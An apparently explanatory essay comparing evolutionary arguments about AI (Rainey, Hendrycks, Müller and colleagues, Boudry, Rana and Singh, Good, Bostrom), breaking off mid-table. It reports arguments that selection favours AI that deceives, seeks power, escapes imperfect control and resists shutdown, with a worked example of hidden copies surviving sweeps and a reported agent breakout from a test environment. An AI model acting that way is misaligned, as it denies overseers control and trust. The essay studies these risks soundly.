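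Rainey anticipates the objection that his argument would apply equally to hammers, which people also make, improve and hand on. He replies that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so people and AI could become dependent on each other much faster than people and hammers. That is a good reason to expect more dependence, but learning is not one of Lewontin's conditions. The argument depends mostly on the copying rule, which would have the same effect with any object that affected how many children people had.

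Rainey wrote that a transition of this kind might emerge without anyone intending it. But unless the law stops her, the daughter can change supplier at eighteen, and her new system may inherit nothing from her mother's. Rainey writes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers at birth and no others moved in later. AI companies do almost the opposite when they send one update to millions of unrelated customers, which makes those customers' systems more alike. An unplanned version of the scheme would therefore have weak heredity. Strengthening it would require legislators to design the scaffold, even if nobody designed what evolved within it.

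### Three routes

In 2023, Rainey called transitions between people and AI "imminently realizable". His later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), is more cautious. In it, he sets out the conditions under which people and AI would count as one evolutionary individual, and describes the analysis as speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), says the paper does not predict that this will happen. The release also announces a workshop on the topic in Plön in November 2026, which had not yet taken place as of early October.

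The new paper concerns transitions that begin with something a lineage has produced itself, as humans have produced AI. Biologists usually picture two independent organisms that meet and merge. The closest biological precedent is the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which began as an animal's own cells. Those cells escaped the body's control and now spread from devil to devil as a separate evolutionary line. Rainey uses the cancer to show that something produced inside an organism can start to evolve independently. He thinks that such a product could instead become a regular part of the offspring. People might not notice this happening with AI, because they would still think of it as a tool.

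He describes three routes by which people and AI might become an individual, and the test for each is whether the composite itself reproduces.

Some AI systems persist without reproducing. Developers retrain and update them, and they keep what they have gained. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system may change human evolution by affecting which people do well, but only the people reproduce, not the human-AI composite. At the extreme, institutions might let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rainey thinks this would edge towards an evolutionary transition, because the AI would act as a scaffold, but that the composite would remain largely outside full individuality unless it reproduced as a unit.

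This route also comes closest to Heylighen's global brain. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked whether growing interdependence could produce an individual made of people and AI. In their opening pages, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in a blog post of the same title, they imagine a worldwide AI that does not replicate and might arise "not by design alone" but through competitive, economic or ecological pressures. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would reproduce and supply the energy, and the AI would be the hub for information.

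Of all the scenarios, a single worldwide system sounds most like a superintelligence, but it has the weakest claim to be a unit of selection because it would have no rivals to outbreed and no offspring to resemble it. Bownds interprets the argument as being about competition between cultures, each combined with its own AI, which would at least provide a population. But Rainey's objection to societies as units of selection would then apply, since adopting an AI model does not enable a culture to have offspring.

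AI systems might copy themselves with variations and form their own lines of descent. People could then enter partnerships with them, much as one microbe did with another. The partnership would reproduce as a unit only if the AI lineages stayed reliably coupled to the people they work with. Their interests could easily diverge, since an AI lineage able to spread by itself might do well while harming its partners. Rainey therefore expects such partnerships to need ways to police or punish cheating, or to choose better partners. Evolvable AI that never settled into a partnership would evolve without people, which is a separate danger.

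Children could inherit AI systems derived from their parents' systems, through the copying rule of 2023 or any other institution that reliably passes them on. The composite of person and AI would then reproduce, because each child with an inherited AI is the offspring of a parent with an AI. Rainey calls this the clearest candidate for a transition that starts within a lineage.

Even a human-AI pairing that passed this test might not be a new kind of organism. For centuries, European families handed farms from parent to child under settled rules, and a family's land affected how many of its children survived. Families with their farms varied, left offspring and passed on their advantages, but nobody would call a family and its farm a new organism. Rainey argues that an inherited AI would be part of the system that links parents and offspring, whereas a beaver's dam may outlast its builder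 but usually remains part of the surroundings. The farm seems to fall between these two cases, and an AI system that a child could sell or switch off might too. Stronger evidence of a new individual would be that neither partner could reproduce without the other, and people are nowhere near depending on AI in that way.

Rainey also suggests that firms could begin to reproduce if they stored their routines in AI systems that others could copy. The human-AI composite would then be a whole organisation.

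### The mitochondrion's position

A merger can be very successful even if one partner loses its independence. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now mainly supplies energy. Rainey warns that evolutionary theory does not guarantee control to the partner that starts a merger. Having made AI would give people no advantage when selection acts on the composite, so they could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

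Having the children would not guarantee that people kept control. Cows bear the calves on a farm, but farmers decide which cows breed. Rainey expects control to go to whichever part of the human-AI unit is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. According to the institute's 2025 release, AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education.

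Still, the warning relies heavily on one ancient merger, and Rao (2026) notes in *Our Eukaryotic Moment* that the order of events remains uncertain. In some theories the mitochondrion came early and helped make the rest of the cell's complexity possible, while in others the host was already quite complex before the bacterium arrived. If the host was complex first, it may have gained control of the merged cell partly because it started with more elaborate machinery. That would be a more comforting precedent for people, who already run the institutions that AI is entering.

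Rainey allows that the archaeon may have engulfed the bacterium or that the bacterium may have invaded the archaeon, so it isn't clear that the bacterium started the merger that left it worse off. The example is good evidence that partners in a merger can end up very unequal, but it doesn't show how likely the partner that starts a merger is to lose.

Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, said in the institute's 2025 release that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy yet led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But those benefits would belong to the larger organisation, and people would be parts of it. Rainey (2023) wrote in the magazine *Max Planck Research* that people today would probably be horrified if they could see the result, although visitors from another planet might marvel at it.

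### Human generations and model generations

A human generation lasts about 25 years. AI systems now change over months and sometimes weeks, according to a paper in *Science China Information Sciences* summarised by the Russian news site Rambler. If a new model appears every six months, there will be 50 model generations in one human generation.

The slower of these two clocks limits how fast selection can change composites that reproduce when people do. Suppose 1 per cent of people have an inherited AI of some superior type, and that these people have 10 per cent more surviving children than everyone else. Suppose too that every child inherits the type perfectly. The ratio of the superior type to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. To reach half the population it has to grow from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes

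ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations, or about 1,200 years.

Even if they had twice as many children as everybody else, it would take nearly seven generations, or about 165 years. Heylighen expected his global brain within a few decades. If superintelligence arrives about that soon, selection on people and their inherited AI will have had almost no time to contribute.

In his essay, Rainey accepts that devices and operating systems will change rapidly, but says that children need to inherit only the state of the algorithms that learned to respond to their parents. A daughter could run her mother's accumulated memories and preferences on a far newer model. This would work well for facts, such as a family's allergies. It is less certain to preserve what made the mother's system a good adviser, because a new model may give quite different advice from the same stored notes.

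The copy's effects would have to stay very close to the original's. If each new model preserved 99 per cent of the resemblance between the mother's system and the daughter's, about 60 per cent (0.99⁵⁰) would remain after 50 new models in 25 years. At 95 per cent, only about 8 per cent would remain. Engineers could aim for higher fidelity, but their customers may prefer a system that gives better advice to one that behaves like their mother's.

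Two species can evolve together even if one reproduces much faster than the other. Many insects inherit bacteria from their mothers, and the bacteria divide many times in the life of one insect. The bacteria have no other way to reach the next generation, so those that make their host less likely to reproduce are less likely to be passed on. Commercial AI models, by contrast, can spread to millions of customers within a year, whether or not those customers have children.

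In the bacteria experiment, researchers could hold back the green strain because they intervened every 48 hours. At the growth rate assumed earlier, if they had waited 50 cycles before choosing communities, each well would have contained about 9,000 green cells for every red one, and there would have been no yellow wells left to choose. If new AI models came out every six months, buyers could select among them 50 times in one human generation. This suggests that AI would adapt to the market while people changed little biologically, unless the law tied each AI lineage very tightly to a human family.

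Habit alone can make people dependent on AI much sooner than this, without natural selection. Many drivers, for example, have stopped reading maps. The 2025 release lists growing reliance on AI for memory, decisions and coordination among the early mechanisms of a possible transition. This reliance is real and may matter a great deal, but it would look the same if no transition were under way. Better evidence would be that people's AI systems resemble their parents' systems more than their neighbours', and that differences between these systems affect how many children their users have.

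### A unit of selection need not be intelligent

Selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may have little to do with intelligence. It would favour an AI system that persuaded its owner to marry young and have five children over one that helped her to win a Nobel Prize and have one child. Rogers and McConnell had yellow communities after 35 cycles of selection for yellow, but there was no reason to expect those communities to be more intelligent. For selection to produce a superintelligent composite, greater intelligence would have to lead to more offspring, generation after generation. Rainey gives reasons to expect people and AI to grow more dependent on each other, but no reason to expect more intelligent composites to have more offspring.

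In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) draws a related distinction between an evolutionary individual, which selection acts on as a whole, and a cognitive individual, which thinks as a whole. Many biological collectives are units of selection but not minds, and a person and an AI system could think together more and more closely without ever reproducing as a pair.

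In Shi's view, a person and an AI would think as a whole only if they maintained memories of events together, changed each other's versions of them, and used the results for many different purposes. Being useful to each other is not enough, since a navigation system may become indispensable to a driver without becoming part of the driver's mind. Suppose instead that a woman and her AI system both have a record of an argument she had with her brother. Her later recollections would change the system's record, and the system's record would change how she remembered the argument. Months later, both would draw on this shared version when they planned a family holiday.

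Shi ranks relations between people and AI in five levels. "Scaffolding" here means support for thinking, not a condition that makes groups reproduce.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could give up the AI without reorganising any mental routines | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, while the person sets the goals and evaluates the results | Common today |
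| Recurrent functional coupling | Person and AI develop lasting routines in which each one's next step depends on the other | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make the pair's future behaviour depend on its history, and each corrects some of the other's errors | Possible in agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI maintain and revise shared memories across many kinds of task, in line with human goals and values | Not established |

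The proposal is theoretical, and Shi acknowledges that treating shared memory as the mark of a mind is a choice. Researchers could still test the proposal by checking whether using an AI system changes what people later remember, whether their recollections change the system's records, and whether these effects carry over from one kind of task to another. They would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as people trusting the machine too much.

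Shi's scale is awkward to apply to Rainey's warning because its highest level requires integration with human goals and error correction that leaves the person in control. A pair in which the AI had taken over would not qualify, however capable it was. So if people ended up in the mitochondrion's position, the result might be a unit of selection without being a shared mind in Shi's sense.

A shared mind wouldn't have to be superintelligent, either. The woman and her AI system might agree perfectly about the argument with her brother and be no better at physics than before. Conversely, an insurance company could price risk better than any rival even if its staff and AI agents shared no memories and left no offspring.

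## The case that selection favours machines over people

Rainey fears that people could end up as the weaker half of a partnership with AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, describes a future in which no lasting partnership forms, selection acts on the AI systems alone, and they need people less and less. Butler reached a similar conclusion in 1863, but Hendrycks builds his argument on Lewontin's three conditions.

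### From competition to selfish machines

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems vary. Firms, armies and individuals give them different tasks and different rules about what they may not do.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever worked.
3. Some systems spread more widely than others.
4. AI systems therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, and natural selection may become a dominant force in their development.
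5. Competition rewards firms and governments that hand more decisions to AI, so the systems that spread are those that need the least human control.
6. Systems that deceive, seek power or follow weak rules have more ways to succeed, so these traits spread too.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, and people will lose control of what comes next.

Machines can have heredity in this sense without having offspring, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse designs, data and training environments from earlier models. Web browsers show how the process can work without biology. Chrome spread because users liked its features, Internet Explorer declined, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome.

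Hendrycks explains why weak rules would spread by comparing an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't. Its owner will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Human checks disappear for a similar reason. If nobody has had to correct a company's advertising AI for a year, paying someone to check it looks like a waste of money.

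"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the paper, even counts a system as selfish if it helps people to build more intelligent AI that they understand less well. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since it also covers software that replaced filing clerks. Selection would lead to catastrophe only if it favoured deception and the pursuit of power, and the argument that it would do so depends mostly on the claim that unscrupulous systems do better.

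Selection can also produce cooperation, usually between relatives or between individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are. He also argues against the idea that people and machines will form a superintelligence together. He accepts that mixed groups might make better decisions at first, because variety helps, but says that people would eventually add no more than toddlers would add to a jury of adults. That comparison is premature if people still add something to what machines can do alone.

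One laboratory building a kind and honest system would not be enough either, because others would build less scrupulous ones. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented cooperation between companies and countries could stop the competition that drives selection.

His claim that Darwinism applies outside biology relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

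change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait of one individual, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, *w̄* is the average number of copies, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between the copies and the original. The covariance measures selection, because it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes during copying.

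An insurer might have 100 AI claims agents, half of which settle 20 per cent of doubtful claims without asking a person, while the other half settle 40 per cent. The more independent agents cost less to run, so the firm makes an average of 1.2 copies of each of them and 0.8 of each of the others. The covariance between an agent's share and its number of copies is 0.02, so the average share rises from 30 to 32 per cent. But if the firm also retrains every copy to ask for help more often, which lowers each one's share by 3 percentage points, the average falls to 29 per cent even though selection favours independence. So AI systems can meet all of Lewontin's conditions while becoming easier to control, provided that somebody corrects the copies strongly enough.

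### Breeders and ecosystems

The insurer in this example decides which agents to copy and how to change them. In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels asked what would happen if people lost that control. The paper is about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*.

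A language model can meet this definition without anything like a body or a womb. Its heritable material includes the instructions people give it, adapters (small add-on files that change its behaviour), and the recipes developers use to merge two models into one. All of these can vary, and people or programs can keep the versions that work best.

The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as developers already do. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which evolves better instructions for language models, and AutoML-Zero, which started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

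In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the standard of success, and whatever persists and spreads becomes more common. The main evidence offered for this view comes from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Programs in it copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray gave none of them a goal such as "steal", but some evolved into parasites that saved resources by leaving out the copying steps and using their neighbours' code instead. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

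Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve without biology or intelligence. It is weaker evidence of how soon modern AI might behave this way. Ray designed his world so that programs could copy themselves without depending on anyone's approval, whereas a language model that annoys its customers can lose its place on the market.

Once such a process began, AI might evolve much faster than organisms do. An animal that learns a useful skill doesn't pass it on in its genes, but an AI system could write what it had learned into its copies. It could also take working parts from elsewhere, much as bacteria can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another species instead of evolving it through mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes an equivalent for software, in which a language model could predict which ability it needed to survive and replicate, then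 find code that supplied it. If it needed to rent computing power, for example, it might find a program for that on the internet within minutes. It would still have to make the program work, but it wouldn't have to evolve one from scratch.

Attempts to control such a population could make the problem worse. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release about the paper, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape it. Pesticides and antibiotics select for resistance in the same way.

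Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of a program, of which 100 can hide. A security sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. This leaves about 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones, so the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies has grown by a factor of 50. If all the survivors multiply at the same rate between sweeps, hidden copies make up a fifth of the population after the second sweep and more than nine tenths after the third. A sweep that missed nothing would end the process, so the paper argues for complete human control over reproduction. The example assumes that some copies can hide from the start. A small outbreak might contain none, in which case a quick but imperfect response could still eliminate it.

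The authors think that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence, simply by using resources that people also need. They reason that even the rabies virus, which has no brain, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

The April paper is more cautious about the present. According to The Brighter Side of News, it says that people still maintain AI systems, that self-improving ones mostly remain inside test environments, and that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves. It also considers the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. Its suggestion that AI may be starting a new major evolutionary transition is harder to assess. Open Forum objects that growing complexity and new forms of teamwork also occur in ordinary evolution, without a major transition. In its view, a lasting symbiosis of people and machines would qualify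 as one, but nobody has yet shown that such a symbiosis exists.

### Wolves, dogs and language models

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much about how the systems will behave. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding.

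They use Darwinian space, a framework Godfrey-Smith set out in 2009, to show what Lewontin's conditions leave out. It treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Each population has a position along several dimensions, and populations near one corner are textbook cases of natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy their traits, whether specialised cells such as eggs and sperm do the reproducing, whether small changes in a trait usually bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck or circumstances. Marginal cases include an empire that grows without producing new empires and a computer virus that spreads without changing.

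Boudry and Friederich add dimensions that are particularly important for technology. They ask whether traits pass only from parents to offspring, whether changes come in small steps or leaps, and how far intelligent agents direct the process.

| | Wolves | Dogs | Present AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with rare random mutations | Very high, with rare random mutations | Near perfect, unless developers make changes |
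| Source of traits | Two parents | Two parents | Earlier models, rivals' ideas and published code |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Usually small | Anything from a small update to a new design |
| Who or what selects | Survival and competition for mates | Mostly breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

Wolves are close to a textbook case of natural selection. Dogs are similar to wolves on most dimensions but differ greatly in who selects them. AI models differ from wolves on nearly every dimension. Some of their success doesn't depend on their own features, just as Internet Explorer stayed popular for years partly because Microsoft stopped users from removing it.

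Müller and his co-authors think that borrowing parts would speed up evolution, while Boudry and Friederich say that it tangles the lines of descent, which leaves natural selection less to act on. Both can be right, so rapid change is poor evidence that natural selection is strong. If every laboratory copies a rival's successful idea within a month, AI will change quickly, but no lineage will keep an advantage long enough for selection to act on it over many generations.

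Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important dimension. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. AI models are far more domesticated than cats by this standard. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5, then trained, tested and released it. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other language models in the wild.

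In their view, Hendrycks therefore uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's broad definition, which includes selection by a breeder. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes largely from blind selection, as when a lion kills cubs fathered by other males. He says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. That is true for deciding whether a population evolves, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

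The objection works against the general claim that selection makes things selfish. It is weaker against the claim that unscrupulous agents earn more, because a human breeder might knowingly prefer a dishonest agent that is profitable. Boudry and Friederich concede much of this, noting that people have bred fighting dogs and that an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction. Domestication gives breeders the traits they select for, so it is reassuring only if they select for the right ones.

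An intelligent system might also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to pretend, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers noticing and correcting the change. The same danger could still arise in other ways. Many researchers argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal after someone switches it off. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside, although Boudry rejects it elsewhere. They accept that if machines did cause people's downfall, it would be little comfort to learn that natural selection was not the cause.

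Selection could become blind again if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich compare this with animals going feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition could produce systems that fought for resources and resisted being switched off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich see no reason why a superintelligence would submit to a slow and wasteful process when it could design its own descendants. Such a system might still be dangerous, but evolutionary theory would be of little use in predicting its aims.

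### Whether competition makes breeders careless

A race between companies could produce results that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines investigate accidents and advertise their safety records, and Pan Am's legal costs after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer over several decades and now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. In both industries, regulation helped give companies a financial reason to invest in safety.

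Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know many of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general AI system has so many uses that nobody can list all its possible failures. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their models. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant breeders worked for thousands of years without any knowledge of genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, and one variety of potato turned out to be poisonous, but people still chose which plants to grow.

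The comparison with aviation is less comforting when AI harms someone other than the buyer. A passenger who chooses a careful airline protects herself, but an insurer that buys a ruthless claims agent may save money while its claimants suffer, so customer demand alone won't make the agent safer. Airlines could also learn from each crash because the rest of the industry survived it. AI developers can learn this way from frequent, visible failures, but not from a first failure that people can't undo. Much therefore depends on whether competition leaves AI's human breeders any choice, which has more to do with organisations than with machines.

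Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Müller and his co-authors say that the comparison with domestication overlooks this, because a later user may select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters even if the company trained the model to be harmless. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He argues that AI is less likely to evolve in a single dangerous direction if different people want different things from it.

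That works where people's preferences differ, but where they agree, many breeders can push in the same direction without intending to. If most users keep the assistant that flatters them, flattery will spread even if none of them would have asked for it. Darwin called this kind of selection "unconscious", and Boudry and Friederich themselves place it between deliberate breeding and blind selection. The harm would come from human preferences, as Boudry says, but it could still be a result nobody chose.

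He and the three authors also disagree about breeding for intelligence. Farmers could select cows for milk without affecting their control over them, but AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over cows. Boudry points out that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, which shows that ability need not create a desire to escape. General ability could still be dangerous, because skill at programming might be very useful for getting out of a computer, while skill at chess is useless for that. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* made this point, citing the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents hadn't gone through generations of blind selection, so the incident supports worries about control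 more than it supports the evolutionary argument.

### The exchange of July 2026

In July, the *Proceedings* published Boudry's commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", with a response. Boudry condenses his earlier essay and argues that the three authors overstate how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the April paper presents as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version is useful. It can also improve its ability to make improvements. But Boudry counts it as breeding because its human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

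Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong. Because people can't read a complex AI system's intentions from its code, they will have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If a system passes all of 10,000 independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. With a million uses a day, that could still mean about 300 failures daily.

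Boudry answered that dog breeders had always judged dogs by their behaviour too. But a dog's hidden fault affects the people near it, whereas every copy of a model may have the same fault and encounter the same trigger on the same day. That is a good reason to test AI more strictly, whether or not it evolves.

Müller and colleagues say that the origin of deception matters little. A system that learned to deceive during training could gain influence over people and use it to obtain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable changes. Boudry thinks that language models only appear deceptive, because they imitate human writing, which includes plenty of lies. A successful lie doesn't help a deployed model to leave more copies, and when developers notice such behaviour, they usually train the next version to avoid it. This account of how deception spreads is persuasive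 for now, but it is less reassuring about the consequences, since people can still lose money to a model that is only imitating a liar.

The two sides also dispute how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but say the abilities make a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible. That shift would also require the copies to keep running, vary in ways that their descendants inherited, and spread faster than people could remove them.

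In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a line of viruses that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI had always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, which was about warning and prevention. Before the pandemic, they said, people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that scientists knew every route or that regulation could have closed them all.

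The broadest disagreement is about precaution. Müller and colleagues quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, saying that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and that several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over the risk of blood clots even though Covid itself was more likely to cause them. He accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment, but questions whether machine learning experts are the right people to judge whether AI will develop desires of its own.

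The Declaration's wording is easier to defend than the paper's extension of it, because "cost-effective" allows a comparison of costs and benefits. Preparing for the worst case gives no guidance on whether a 1 per cent risk justifies the same sacrifice as a 50 per cent risk. The dispute hardly matters for one important measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry supports the ban because he too thinks that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous.

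They differ on how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting feral ones. He notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, but that is partly because the parasites that did so died out too. People would also need the defending systems to stay obedient, which is itself in dispute.

### Testing for evolvability

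A ban on self-replicating agents would catch a program that copies itself onto strangers' computers. It might miss a company that slowly turned its breeding programme over to software. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose that developers assess each AI system for five properties, looking at the whole arrangement of models, memory and tools:

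- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its copies inherit instructions, memories, tools or other changes.
- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its own instructions.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, profit or simple survival.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

An insurer could build a system with most of these properties without noticing. Its AI claims agents might keep notes on what worked and revise their own instructions every week. New agents might start with the notes of the cheapest old ones, and all of them might have access to the payments system. The system would then have inheritance, variation, selection and access to the outside world, but it would still need a manager to decide when to start new agents. If the directors automated that job to save a salary, the system would have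 all five properties without any agent having escaped.

At that point the firm could still decide what counts as success, so this would not yet be a full ecosystem scenario. But if the firm judged agents only by low cost, those that settled claims without asking anyone would multiply, and nobody would see the individual decisions that produced the change. People can gradually lose influence in this way even while every machine does its assigned job.

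To make such changes visible, Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of instructions, memories, adapters and merged models. They also propose, as conditions for release, that no agent obtain computing power or deploy itself without supervision, that each variant carry a signature its developer can revoke, and that developers test whether they can still shut the system down in unfamiliar situations.

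Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules. The proposal gives no figures for how much inheritance or variation is too much, and it includes no test of whether the five properties predict trouble. But lineage records would give both sides evidence they now lack, by showing whether independent or deceptive agents left more descendants over several generations, and whether retraining reversed the trend, as it did for the insurer that corrected every copy.

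## The case that superintelligence will be built on purpose

AI laboratories are deliberately trying to produce new abilities, whereas an insurer that automated the breeding of its claims agents might produce them unintentionally. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic is one of several companies working on AI that can improve itself with little or no human help. Many people therefore expect a single-agent scenario, in which one AI system with its own goals becomes superintelligent, often by improving itself, before any network or evolving population does.

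### Good's chain of machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He recommended building such a machine, opening the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building one early, and he thought people would probably do so before the end of the twentieth century.

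A machine could beat every individual at every intellectual task and still be a worse designer than the organisation that built it. No single person could design a modern AI model together with the chips it runs on and the factory that makes them. To start Good's chain, the machine would have to be a better designer than a large, well-equipped team of specialists, or there would have to be many copies of it.

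The chain could also run forever without an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, but none is as much as 22 per cent better than the first. Good's argument shows that improvement can continue, but an explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast.

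### Why Bostrom expected machines to overtake networks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared several routes to superintelligence, including better brains, better networks and organisations, and machine intelligence. He thought networks and organisations might eventually reach a weak form of collective superintelligence, but that they would more likely make people gradually better at solving problems, including how to build intelligent machines.

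One of his reasons was speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about 2 billion cycles. That ratio of ten million overstates the machine's advantage, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, but it suggests that a machine could think much faster. Signals also travel through a computer far faster than they travel along nerves.

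Another reason was that programs can be copied. An insurance company that needs a second expert in flood risk has to find one or spend years training one. If its expert is a program, it can start another copy the same afternoon. To show how much this could matter for research, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the long-running growth in computer chip power now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company with artificial researchers could run about 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

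Bostrom also thought that machines would work together more easily than people do. People have to put their thoughts into words, which colleagues may misunderstand. Copies of one program could share memories directly, and Genewein and colleagues add that similar AI systems could also pool the adjustments each makes as it learns. Firms spend much of their effort on supervision and bargaining because their employees have careers and loyalties of their own. Copies with the same goal would need much less of both.

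However, copies of a model don't necessarily share goals. The two insurers described earlier would both gain by sharing flood data but don't. If each put a copy of the same model in charge of its data and trained it to maximise that firm's profit, the copies would face the same dilemma as the people they replaced. They would cooperate reliably only if their owners trained them to pursue the same goal.

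Most of the advantages Bostrom describes would also help a firm that mixed people with AI. They favour machines working alone only where people slow the rest of the system down, for example when thousands of agents have to wait for a manager to read their reports. We can't tell from processor speed whether the manager also adds something the agents lack.

### Four routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts who may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, the experts could match the superintelligence by building one themselves and using its answers. The superintelligence should also do the same work about ten times faster.

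They also considered calling a system superintelligent once it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected this definition for their own purposes, partly because people would still be needed to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile. But the definition describes what would have to happen for human-machine systems to lose their advantage.

They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all be under way at once.

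| Route | What would raise ability | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
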